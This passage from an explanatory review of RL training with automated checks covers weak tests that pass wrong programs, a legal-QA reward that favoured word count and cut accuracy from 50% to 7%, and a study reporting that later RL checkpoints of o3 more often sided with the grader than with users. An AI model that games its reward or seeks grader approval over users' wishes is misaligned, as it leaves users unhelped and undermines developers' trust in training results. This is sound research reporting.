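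Extra attempts can also make results worse, because they go mostly to hard problems, where a wrong answer can be more likely to pass the check than a correct one. Suppose half of all problems are easy, with an 80% chance of success per attempt and no false passes. The other half are hard, with a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance of a false pass. A correct answer earns 1 point, an accepted wrong answer loses 1 point, and giving up scores 0. The average score is 0.39 with one attempt, 0.45 with three and 0.20 with a hundred. When Stroebl and colleagues scored real models this way, the best number of attempts was often below 10. For weak models, it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded the reward for a right one.

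They warn that the same errors get into training data, since rejection sampling keeps every response that passes. He and colleagues measured how many of those responses are correct. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for competition problems and checked them with TACO, an existing collection of tests. Of the programs that passed, 96% were correct on the easiest problems but only 18% on the hardest. GRPO makes this worse by giving the most weight to rare successes. If only one response in eight passes and it is wrong, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, which raises its probability.

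Better tests are fairly cheap to produce. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs that generate difficult inputs, including ones designed to defeat slow or careless solutions. They got the correct outputs by running existing human-written solutions. This cost 23 cents per problem, or about $6,100 for all 26,600 problems. With these tests, the share of passing programs that were correct rose from 18% to 56% on the hardest problems.

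They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each set of tests. They also tried rejection-sampling fine-tuning with one response per problem. The table shows results on 105 new problems.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| GRPO with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| GRPO with the new tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |
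| Fine-tuning on responses that passed the new tests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuning on responses that failed them | 34.0% | 54.9% |

With the weaker tests, GRPO did not improve the model's single-attempt accuracy. With only 105 problems, the differences in the first column are too small to be conclusive, but the gap of nearly 8 points within ten attempts is more convincing. One round of fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses lowered single-attempt accuracy. One round was not enough in Chaudhry's experiment either.

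### Scores that miss the task

A program can score answers without error and still measure the wrong thing. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on legal questions with yes-or-no answers. The reward counted words, citations and legal jargon, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The reward rose steadily, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

The model stated a clear answer to 90% of questions before training and 11% afterwards. The reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit, so most were cut off before the answer line. The researchers can't tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself. A small KL penalty did not prevent the drop. The researchers recommend rewarding correctness, or at least the presence of an answer.

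This is the overoptimisation that earlier sections described for learned reward models, but with a much cruder proxy. The researchers could easily spot the failure because they knew the right answers, whereas a team that had only the score would think the same training run had succeeded.

### Learning to please the grader

Heavy reinforcement learning may also affect what a model tries to achieve. When a grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that aims to help users behaves the same way as one that aims to satisfy the grader. Both get the same score, so scores give training no basis for favouring either one. The difference matters only when the grader rewards something other than what users want.

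In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI created such a conflict on purpose. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often. This suggests that the tendency grows with the amount of reinforcement learning, though the result comes from a single run and safety training might change it.

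*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. For example, if a run divides its time equally between 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one of them can earn reward in 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader will accept can earn reward in all of it. Genuine skills that apply to every task benefit in the same way. When answers are easy to check, developers can easily add new kinds of task, but if the prediction is right, doing so also strengthens the model's tendency to work out what the grader will accept.
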